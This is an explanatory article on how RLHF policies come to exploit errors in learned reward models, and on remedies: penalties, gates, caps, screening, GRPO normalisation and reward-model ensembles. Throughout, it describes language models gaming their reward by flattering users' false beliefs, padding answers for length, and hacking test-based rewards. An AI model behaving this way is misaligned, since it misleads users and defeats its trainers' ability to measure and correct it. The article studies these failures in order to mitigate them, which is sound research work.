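# Downweighting suspected exploitative responses when training on a learned reward model

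## How a reward model comes to reinforce bad responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model produces far more answers in training than people can judge, so developers first train a *reward model* to predict the judgements, then train the language model, called the *policy*, to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's predictions are sometimes wrong, and when a bad answer gets a high score, training makes similar answers more common. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation. Some remedies keep the reward model but reduce the influence of answers whose scores look suspicious.

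### The training loop

Training starts from pairs. A language model that has already learnt to imitate example answers writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person (in some versions another AI model) marks the better one. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard recipe. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

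P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score. When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice, so lowering the loss makes the recorded choices more probable. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing.

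Then reinforcement learning begins. The policy writes several responses to a prompt and the reward model scores each of them. Subtracting a baseline from each score, here the mean score of the group, leaves the *advantage*. A response that beats its group has a positive advantage, and the update makes it more likely; a negative advantage makes it less likely. The policy-gradient update moves the policy's parameters along a sum with one term per response:

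advantage × gradient of the log-probability of the response

The size of the advantage determines how strongly each term affects the update. Its sign determines whether the response becomes more or less likely, at least to a first approximation and when each response is considered alone, as Ono and colleagues point out. No person looks at these responses, so the score is the only information about their quality that the update uses.

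Most implementations also include a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere. A coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. The penalty discourages changes that improve the answers as well as changes that make them worse, and how well it protects against bad responses depends on the setting.

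### A scoring error and its amplification

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks which stretch stands out most. No stretch does. The policy writes four responses, and for illustration each has a known true quality on the same scale as the score:

| Response | Score | Advantage from the score | True quality | Advantage from true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
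| Agrees and names a stretch | 2.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Corrects the mistake clearly | 1.2 | +0.2 | 1.2 | +0.7 |
| Corrects it clumsily | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Dodges the question | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The reward model scores only the first response incorrectly, but this changes that response's advantage from −0.5 to +1.0, so the update now encourages agreement with the mistake. The same error raises the group mean from 0.5 to 1.0, so the update discourages the third response, which is correct and would otherwise have been slightly encouraged. Ono and colleagues also note that one large error can change the signs of the advantages of other responses in its group.

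A response is *over-scored* when its score is higher than its true quality warrants, as in the first row. An over-scored response does little harm if no other responses resemble it. An *exploitative* response is an over-scored response of a kind that training makes more frequent because of the scoring error. For example, agreeing with users' mistakes is exploitative if it is over-scored on many prompts. The term doesn't imply that the policy intends to exploit the error, since the update rule is enough to make these responses more frequent.

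So there is an error in the scores, and there is what training does with it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, pulled the two apart for this very example (sycophancy is the usual name for agreeing with a user's mistakes). When optimisation is weak, their analysis gives the change in the share of agreeing responses as approximately

(1/β) × p(1 − p) × (mean score of agreeing responses − mean score of correcting responses)

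where p is the share of agreeing responses before training. The last factor is the fault in the scores and the other two are the amplification. A policy that never agrees with falsehoods has p = 0, and then even a badly biased reward model has nothing to amplify. Under strong optimisation the averages no longer settle the matter, because a few agreeing responses with extreme scores can outweigh a better average among the corrections.

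To measure the gap in scores, Shapira and colleagues took questions with a planted user error and had a model write 128 responses to each, with instructions to endorse the error in 64 and correct it in the other 64. They then scored the responses with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average than the corrections. Because the model was instructed to write both kinds of response, this figure does not show how often a policy would flatter users without being told to.

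To produce the amplification, they used *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes n responses to a prompt and the one with the highest score becomes the answer. A larger n selects more strongly for high scores without changing the policy. Increasing n led to more agreement with the user's error on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less on the remaining prompts. The selection rule was the same for both groups, which differed only in whether agreement scored higher or lower.

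Fitting the preference data more closely would not necessarily help. If annotators tend to favour answers that side with the user, a reward model that reproduces their choices perfectly will also tend to score those answers higher.

Length is the other familiar case. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between score and length across 4,000 responses. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) grouped responses by length into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or a piece of one) and compared scores before and after reinforcement learning within each bin. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, the improvement at equal length was only 2% of the total gain in score, which shows that a policy can earn nearly all of its extra reward by changing a single feature of its responses. Longer answers are sometimes better, so neither result proves that the long responses were over-scored.

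### Why the highest scores carry the largest errors

Even a reward model with no systematic bias tends to overrate the response it scores highest. Suppose 16 responses are equally good and their scoring errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top-scoring response is then the one with the largest error, which averages about 1.77. The average is 1.03 with 4 responses and 2.07 with 32. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated the item's value.

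If true quality varies too, part of the lead is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the split for the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and both normally distributed. Of a response's lead over the average score, the fraction that one should expect to be genuine is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

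With equal variances, half of the lead is genuine. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of true quality, a fifth is.

Independent errors in the reward model waste some of the training signal, but they affect responses with different features from one prompt to the next, so their effects largely cancel over thousands of updates. Errors tied to a recognisable kind of response push the policy in the same direction every time, so their effects build up.

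The exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score / β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose 10% of the original policy's responses are flattering, and they are as good as the rest, but the reward model adds an unearned bonus of three times β to each one's score. The optimum multiplies their odds by e³, about 20, which raises their share from 10% to 69%. A bonus of five times β raises it to 94%. Training moves towards this optimum in steps, and each step samples from the policy produced by the previous one, so a kind of response that was rare at first soon appears in most groups.

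### The experiment with a gold reward model

Tracking this process with human judges would be expensive, since every point on the curve needs new comparisons. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the judges with a *gold reward model*, a stronger model whose score stands in for true quality and is not the training reward. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. In the main experiments, they then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one of the smaller reward models, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, while tracking the gold score.

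The small reward model's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, reached a peak and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b as coefficients to fit, two formulas describe the gold score well:

- best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The first curve peaks at d = a/2b. At twice that distance it is back at zero, so the optimised responses are no better than the original policy's. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of a run up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of any size did little better than guessing. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, ended with almost the same gap between the two scores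 as the smaller one.

Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall in true quality, because under the variance formula above, quality would keep rising with the score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among the training pairs, the reward model will keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps.

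Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for best-of-n and some related sampling methods, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so it may rise and then fall, rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall and then rise. In practice, a rise followed by a fall is common enough that RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* presents it as the recurring pattern in RLHF runs, where the training reward looks healthy while results on separate evaluations peak and then decline.

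Later experiments reuse the design with newer models. Ono and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as gold for their smaller policies and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. In their summarisation runs with ordinary reinforcement learning, the training reward model's accuracy on the policy's current responses fell towards 50%, or chance, as the policy drifted from its starting point. The effect on performance varied widely. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy beat the reference answers 37.8% of the time before reinforcement learning and 26.9% after it. On summarisation, a 3-billion-parameter policy's win rate rose from 35.6% to 89.9% under the same algorithm.

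*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) scaled the gold model up to 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score that selection could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Increasing the comparisons a hundredfold, from 3,000 to 300,000, raises this term by only about a quarter, so collecting more preferences reduces the problem but leaves much of it in place.

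The weakness of all these experiments is that the gold model's scores can also be wrong. If the gold model overrates flattery and the small reward model learns the same error from its labels, a policy that becomes more flattering scores higher under both models, and its training looks successful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that correlation between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to real settings. Researchers can also use the gold score to tune their methods, which is not possible in a real training run. Ono and colleagues, for instance, chose the settings for every method they compared, including their own, by its win rate under the gold model. Such comparisons show how each method performs when well tuned, but a developer without a gold model may not find the same settings.

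### Judging a response without its true quality

Outside such experiments, developers have no gold score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the reward used in training, but developers can't observe the true objective. If they could compute the true objective, they would train on it directly instead of using a reward model.

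The developer therefore needs evidence other than the reward itself to suspect a response. A *check* is any signal that helps to judge whether a response is over-scored, such as disagreement among several reward models, a detector trained on known exploits, an AI judge's verdict or a human audit. Once a check flags a response, the developer can subtract from its reward, scale the reward down or leave the response out of the update.

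Two rates describe how well a check works. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of exploitative responses that it flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of legitimate responses that it flags. Imagine 1,000 responses, 100 of them exploitative:

| | Exploitative | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

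The TPR is 80/100, or 80%, and the FPR is 90/900, or 10%. More than half of the flagged responses (90 of 170) are legitimate, because legitimate responses outnumber exploitative ones nine to one. Early in training, when perhaps 10 responses in 1,000 are exploitative, the same rates give 8 correct flags and 99 false ones.

Filling in such a table requires knowing which column each response belongs in. In an experiment, researchers can sort the responses with the gold model or plant the exploits themselves. In a real training run, people have to label a sample by hand, and they may share the biases that misled the reward model. Raters who like to see the user proved right will approve a flattering answer in an audit as readily as they preferred it in the original comparison.

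Shapira and colleagues propose an automatic penalty on agreement with false beliefs, which requires a detector of agreement. They concede that users often only hint at what they believe, and that a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a soft endorsement. Any such detector would be noisy, and a policy trained against it might also learn to exploit its systematic mistakes.

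## Ways to reduce the reinforcement of a suspected response

Suppose for now that the check flags every exploitative response and no legitimate one. The developer still has to decide what to do with a flagged response. They can change its reward before the training code subtracts the baseline, change its advantage afterwards, or drop it from the update. This choice affects the other responses in the group as well as the flagged one.

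### The formulas

Let r be the score, r′ the corrected reward, A the advantage, and c the check's output (1 for a flagged response, 0 otherwise).

| Correction | Formula |
|---|---|
| Penalty of size λ | r′ = r − λ × c |
| Gate g, between 0 and 1 | r′ = g × r |
| Cap at C | r′ = min(r, C) |
| Advantage weight w | A′ = w × A |
| Screening | the flagged response's term leaves the update |

A penalty can also use a fractional c, so that it grows with the suspicion. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tried both a fixed penalty, subtracted whenever the check's score passed a threshold, and a penalty proportional to the score. In their coding tasks, where the reward came from tests and not from a learned reward model, the fixed penalty was normally 3 points, the same as the reward for a correct program.

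A developer can also subtract several penalties from the reward at once, each with its own weight. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for medical multiple-choice questions, again with a reward for verified answers. One penalty was based on how closely the model's reasoning resembled stock phrases that give an answer without any argument, and it applied only when the similarity was above a threshold. The other subtracted a fixed amount when the model wrote too many words before its marked reasoning section.

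A gate multiplies a response's reward by a factor that falls as suspicion rises. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to estimate the probability a that a response is genuine, and set the factor to g = a^γ, where γ controls the severity. With γ = 2, a response with a = 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward and one with a = 0.2 keeps 4%. Among responses that the reward model scored above 0.85, exploitative ones kept 5 to 7% of their reward on average and genuine ones 78 to 82%. The genuine responses lost about a fifth because the detector seldom gave them a probability very close to 1. Raising γ from zero at first both reduced exploitation and improved task performance. Past γ = 2 (3 for coding), exploitation kept falling, but the gate began to suppress legitimate behaviour too.

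### One group of four responses

In this example, four responses to one prompt have scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1. The first is exploitative and the rest are legitimate. The mean score is 2, so the uncorrected advantages are +2, 0, −1 and −1. Each row below gives the factor that multiplies each response's gradient after a correction.

| Correction | Exploitative, score 4 | Legitimate, score 2 | Legitimate, score 1 | Legitimate, score 1 |
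|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Penalty of 4 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate of 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Cap at 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Advantage weight of 0.25 | +0.5 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Screening before the baseline | none | +2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Screening after the baseline | none | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The penalty applies to one reward but changes all four advantages, because it lowers the group mean from 2 to 1. In a group of n responses, a penalty p on one response lowers its advantage by p × (n − 1)/n and raises every other advantage by p/n. Here the flagged response's advantage falls by 3 and each of the others rises by 1. With 16 responses per prompt, as Wong and colleagues used, the same penalty would lower the flagged response's advantage by 3.75 and raise each of the others by 0.25.

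These side effects are mostly helpful. The response with a score of 2 is the best legitimate answer in the group, but the uncorrected update does not reinforce it because the inflated score of 4 raises the group mean to 2. The penalty lowers the mean and gives this response the largest advantage. If the exploitative response deserves a score of 0, a penalty of 4 removes the scoring error and makes all four advantages correct. If it deserves a 1, the gate of 0.25 does so instead. Even with a check that always correctly identifies whether a score is wrong, a developer rarely knows the size of the error.

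The penalty of 4 makes the exploitative response less likely. A weight of 0.25 leaves its advantage positive, so training still reinforces it, only more slowly. No weight between 0 and 1 can make a positive advantage negative. (The weights of Ono and colleagues can, because they have no floor at zero.) If an exploit is still rare, it may be enough to stop reinforcing it. Once the policy produces it often, ending the reinforcement doesn't make it less common, so the developer needs a negative advantage to reduce it.

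### The inflated baseline

A second weakness of an advantage weight is that it leaves the exploitative score of 4 in the baseline, because the training code computes the baseline before applying the weight. In the table, the best legitimate response still gets an advantage of 0 and the other two still get −1, the same as with no correction.

The problem is clearest with screening after the baseline. The exploitative response contributes nothing to the update, but no legitimate response is encouraged, and two are fully discouraged. Suppose the policy could write only these four responses, each with probability 1/4. Because probabilities must add up to one, pushing down the two weakest responses raises the probabilities of the other two equally. The exploitative response therefore becomes more likely even though its own term has been removed from the update. The four probabilities change as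 they would if it had scored 2, the group mean, and the cap at 2 has the same effect.

In the same calculation, a weight of 0.25 cuts the growth of the exploitative response to about 44% of its uncorrected rate, not to the 25% one might expect. A real policy can write far more than four responses, and much of the probability would go to answers outside the group, but nothing directs that probability towards good answers.

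The developer can fix this by computing the baseline from the rewards that the update will use. Wong and colleagues excluded flagged responses from the advantage calculation, which corresponds to the row with +2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. Those advantages sum to zero, and in the four-response world the exploitative response's probability would not change. They still applied the KL penalty to flagged responses, to keep the total penalty for drifting comparable with runs that had no screening. With an advantage weight, the developer can use a weighted mean as the baseline. In the example, this lowers the baseline from 2 to 1.54 and gives the best legitimate response an advantage of +0.46.

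Some algorithms learn the baseline instead of taking it from the group. Tarek and Beheshti trained a small network to predict the total reward, including penalties, and subtracted its prediction. With a learned baseline, a penalty on one response does not change the advantages of the others until the network learns to expect lower rewards. But a learned baseline should depend only on the prompt, and theirs took its input from the text the model had generated. To the extent that the network learnt to predict a penalty from that text, subtracting the prediction would cancel the penalty.

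### Gates and negative scores

Multiplying a suspected response's reward by 0.25 lowers a reward of 4 to 1 but raises a reward of −4 to −1. Reward model scores can easily be negative, because training determines only the differences between them.

Subtracting 5 from every score in the example gives −1, −3, −4 and −4 and leaves the uncorrected advantages unchanged. But the gate now raises the exploitative response's reward from −1 to −0.25 and its advantage from +2 to about +2.56, so it strengthens the reinforcement it was meant to weaken. If 5 is added to every score instead, the gate removes 6.75 points from the exploitative response, which may be a much more severe penalty than the developer intended.

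Subtracting a penalty of 4 lowers any score by 4, but multiplying a negative score by a gate between 0 and 1 raises it. A developer who uses a gate therefore has to set a zero point first, for example by converting scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Another solution is to choose a low reference score m and gate only the distance above it, so that r′ = m + g × (r − m). Scores below m need separate treatment because this formula would raise them.

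### Dividing by the standard deviation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, adds a step after subtracting the mean:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a developer multiplies every reward in a group by 0.1, the numerator and denominator of each advantage shrink together, so the advantages barely change. They change at all only because the denominator includes a small constant to prevent division by zero. A developer who distrusts the reward model on some kind of prompt therefore achieves almost nothing by scaling down all the rewards there, and has to scale the advantages after the division instead.

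A correction to a single response still has an effect after the division, though its size changes. In the example, the gate of 0.25 gives advantages of −0.25 and +0.75 before the division, and −0.58 and +1.73 after it. The division also limits the effect of a large penalty, because no advantage in a group of four can go below −√3, or about −1.73. Raising the penalty from 4 to 40 changes the normalised advantages to −1.73, +0.62, +0.56 and +0.56, and shrinks the gap between the best legitimate response and the other two legitimate responses from 1.41 to 0.06. An oversized penalty therefore adds little discouragement and removes most of the training signal about the quality of legitimate responses.

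Dividing by the standard deviation also gives some groups more influence than others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates this with pass-or-fail rewards in a group that splits seven to one. The group's standard deviation is small, so the division multiplies its advantages by about 3, compared with 2 for an even split. Penalizing one response in a group of eight equally scored responses produces the same split, and the flagged response gets an advantage of −2.65 whatever the size of the penalty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) expresses the general effect as a derivative, which works out to a factor of 1/√(p(1 − p)) for a prompt on which a share p of responses succeed. At p = 0.99 the factor is about 10.

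*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this unequal weighting as a bias and proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division. Ono and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, while Wong and colleagues kept the division. A penalty or gate tuned under one algorithm may therefore have a different effect under the other.

### Groups with nothing legitimate in them

Once an exploit has spread, the check may flag every response in a group. Suppose four exploitative responses score 5, 4, 4 and 3. A penalty of 4 on each gives 1, 0, 0 and −1, and subtracting the mean leaves advantages of +1, 0, 0 and −1, the same as without the penalty. Training still reinforces the response that exploits the reward model best. A gate of 0.25 on all four shrinks the advantages to a quarter of their size, but GRPO restores them when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

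Screening avoids that mistake by discarding the whole group, which then contributes nothing to training. A group with only one unflagged response also contributes nothing, because the mean is that response's own reward and its advantage is therefore zero. Wong and colleagues report that heavy screening sharply increased the number of groups without usable differences in reward, which effectively reduced the batch size from its nominal 256 responses per step. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, routinely removes such groups. A drawback of screening is that the prompts it removes are those where exploitation is most common.

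A graded check can help when every response in a group is flagged, because a penalty that grows with suspicion may reverse the order of their rewards. A baseline learnt from earlier responses to similar prompts can also help. Four penalised responses would all score below such a baseline and become less likely, at least until the baseline adjusts to the lower rewards.

### Caps and bounded rewards

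Capping the reward requires no separate check, because any very high score counts as suspicious. One reason to do this is that the highest scores tend to have the largest errors. Once a score is above the cap, raising it further earns the policy no more reward. But two good responses above the cap also receive the same reward, and if a whole group scores above it, all the advantages are zero.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared hard ceilings, such as min(r, 5), with smoother ways of limiting the reward. They found that lower ceilings reduced reward hacking, and then proposed a curve that flattens gradually:

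r′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

Here r_ref is the score of a reference response, which the model wrote before reinforcement learning. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so the new reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that the response is better than the reference. Raising a response's lead over the reference from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03. By default the method averages over ten reference responses, but using only one worked about as well. Leaving out the reference score gave much worse results.

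With a reference score of 1, the formula gives the four responses in the group rewards of about 0.95, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.50, and advantages of +0.28, +0.06, −0.17 and −0.17. Before the formula was applied, the gap between the exploitative response and the best legitimate one was twice the gap between the best legitimate one and the other two. Now the two gaps are about equal. The exploitative response still gets the largest advantage, because a curve that always rises with the score cannot change the order of responses. It can only limit how much more the policy gains by exploiting the same error harder.

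In the main comparison, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, on about 33,000 prompts. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged the results on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark against the model from before reinforcement learning, so a 50% win rate means no change. The win rates below are adjusted for length. The starting model's average response length was 899. The running mean is written μ and the running standard deviation s.

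| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised, (r − μ)/s | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to within s of μ | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Sigmoid, as above | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping failed even though it limits the reward. Its ceiling depends on the running mean, which rises with the policy's scores, so the policy can keep gaining. The minimum-maximum method's success is harder to attribute to suspicion of high scores, because at any moment the method rescales rewards linearly and compresses differences between high scores no more than differences between low ones. It also makes rewards smaller relative to the KL penalty, and Fu and colleagues found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Part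 of the benefit of bounding rewards may therefore come from keeping the policy closer to its starting point. However, the sigmoid held up better during a second epoch (a second pass through the prompts), when the minimum-maximum method's win rate declined.

Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's benefit to the critic, which has trouble learning from very large rewards. GRPO has no critic, and its results were mixed. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 on unchanged scores. It also fell with sigmoid rewards, but ended near 0.62. With Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-4B, unchanged scores finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81. GRPO's division probably also contributes to the mixed results. In the four-response group, it brings the exploitative response's advantage to 1.63 without the sigmoid and 1.50 with it, which removes most of the compression.

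Fu and colleagues acknowledge that reward shaping did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly lengthened the period in which a developer could stop training and still have a good model.

Bounding the reward loses some of the information in high scores that are deserved. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted preference matched the judge's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 over the reference, and less well beyond that. A bounded reward therefore compresses the less reliable differences, but some of them are real, and how many depends on the task. Among the responses with rewards above 0.85 that Beigi and colleagues examined, 32 were genuine and 74 exploitative in the sycophancy task, compared with 2 and 303 in the coding task. Flattening that range would lose almost no useful information in coding. In the sycophancy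 task, 3 in 10 of the affected responses would be good answers, and they would lose most of their advantage over mediocre ones.

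## Penalising responses on which several reward models disagree

A developer without a gold reward model needs another check, and no real check is perfect. One option is to run the reward model's training procedure several times, which produces several reward models, together called an *ensemble*. If they give the same response different scores, at most one of those scores can be right, so their disagreement is evidence that the response's quality is uncertain.

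### Where the disagreement comes from

Reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds start with different values for some parameters and process the data in a different order. They all learn to reproduce the annotators' choices, so they give similar scores to responses like those in the training data. The comparisons don't determine the scores of unfamiliar responses, so each model extrapolates differently.

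Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times from different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models agreed with people on 71.4% of held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points between models, so held-out accuracy barely distinguished them. Each model then picked the summary it scored highest out of 64. On average, this pick scored 2.21 points above a random summary under the model that chose it, 1.96 under models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 under models from other runs. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's responses became less similar, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

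### Three rules for combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were the first to study ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in language models. They compared three rules for turning the ensemble's scores into one reward:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation
- mean − λ × variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation

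Using the mean score as the reward dilutes an error but does not penalise disagreement. If one model in five overrates a response by 5 points, the reward still rises by 1 point. Using the minimum score protects against overrating as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. The third rule treats the variance of the scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean, as a sign of possible exploitation and applies a larger penalty when the variance is higher.

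Suppose three reward models score three responses to the same prompt, and λ is 0.5:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sound | 4, 5, 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |
| Strange | 6, 3, 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The sound response is the best of the three. The strange one resembles nothing in the training data, and a developer who used only the first model would have reinforced it most. All three rules rank the strange response last. But the padded response, which repeats itself at length, ranks first under every rule because all three models have the same bias towards length. Raising λ can't help, since the variance of the padded response's scores (5, 5, 5) is zero.

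The conservative rules can even reinforce padding more strongly than the mean does. Under the mean, the three advantages are +1, 0 and −1. Under the minimum, they are +2.33, +0.33 and −2.67, because the strange response's low reward lowers the baseline. If the training code then divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, the padded response's advantage is 1.22 under the mean and 1.14 under the minimum. This removes the increase, but the padded response still has the largest advantage.

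The minimum and the variance also require scores on a common scale, which training does not guarantee. If the third model added 10 to all its scores here, the minimum for the strange response would rise from 0 to 3. The variance would become largest for the padded response, on which the models agree, and smallest for the strange one. Advantages computed from the mean would not change, because the added constant cancels. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the scale by adding a small term to the reward model's loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

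### Five reward models that differ only in their seed

Coste and colleagues reused the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues with openly available models. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the reward models in the main runs had 44 million. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with the same settings but different seeds. Because human annotators often disagree roughly a quarter of the time, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random in some runs.

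They ran best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never started to fall with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy. Someone reading the responses might notice a smaller improvement than these percentages suggest. With noisy labels, the ensemble's choice beat the single model's on 58% of prompts under any of the three rules, although with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models the figure was 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty.

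Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum score or penalising variance reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, stopping it required a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

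The ensemble's variance during training helps to explain the difference. With noisy labels, training on the mean reward increased the variance about 2.5-fold, as the policy moved towards responses that only some members overrated. With a variance penalty, the variance rose by about 20%. Ensembles of four models did clearly better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth model helped little.

Random label flips are easy for an ensemble to handle because they don't teach its members a shared preference. Coste and colleagues' design, like that of Gao and colleagues, also leaves out annotators who favour flattery. However, the ensemble members did not always share a length bias. In Coste and colleagues' sample outputs, PPO on a single reward model produced long, repetitive answers, while the ensembles' answers were mostly more sensible.

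Although many values of λ worked in these experiments, it's still a setting that somebody has to choose. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from one formula. They treat the score as uncertain and imagine an adversary who may shift its distribution downwards but pays for every departure from what the ensemble suggests. The resulting reward is

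−b × log(average of exp(−r/b) over the members)

where b is the price the adversary pays. A very high price gives the mean and a price near zero gives the minimum. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the formula becomes mean − variance/(2b), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2b).

They suggest setting b equal to the KL coefficient, so that λ needs no tuning. With a coefficient of 0.01, λ would be 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that Coste and colleagues used. Hahami and colleagues concede that a tuned λ may be compensating for variances that do not match the real uncertainty. The variance estimates are rough, since with five members the typical error is about 71% of the variance itself, so a penalty of 2 points could easily have been 1 or 3. A large λ can also push the reward below every member's score. For the strange response, λ = 1 gives a reward of −3, while the full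 formula gives 0.55.

### Training the members to differ

Five full reward models take a lot of compute and memory, but five that share most of their parameters may be too similar to disagree usefully. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to solve both problems in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a pair of small matrices alongside them, so every member of the ensemble can share one frozen model. Starting each member's matrices from different random values was not enough to make the members diverse.

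The researchers therefore rewarded diversity directly. They stacked one small matrix from each member on top of the others. The stack has only as many independent directions as a single member's matrix if the members are identical, and up to five times as many if they are unrelated. The exact number of directions is very hard to optimise, so the training loss used the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the stack's singular values, which tends to grow with that number. They divided the norm by the stack's overall size so that training could not raise the result simply by making the weights bigger.

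The diversity term had a modest effect on accuracy. With Llama2-7B as the base, accuracy on held-out comparisons was 68.5% for a single fully fine-tuned reward model, 71.0% for a plain LoRA ensemble and 72.0% for the diverse one. With a smaller base, both ensembles reached 69.7%. The term had a clearer effect on the uncertainty estimates. The plain ensemble's disagreement rose sharply early in training and then hardly differed between good responses and those of an over-optimised policy, whereas the diverse ensemble's disagreement rose gradually as the policy drifted.

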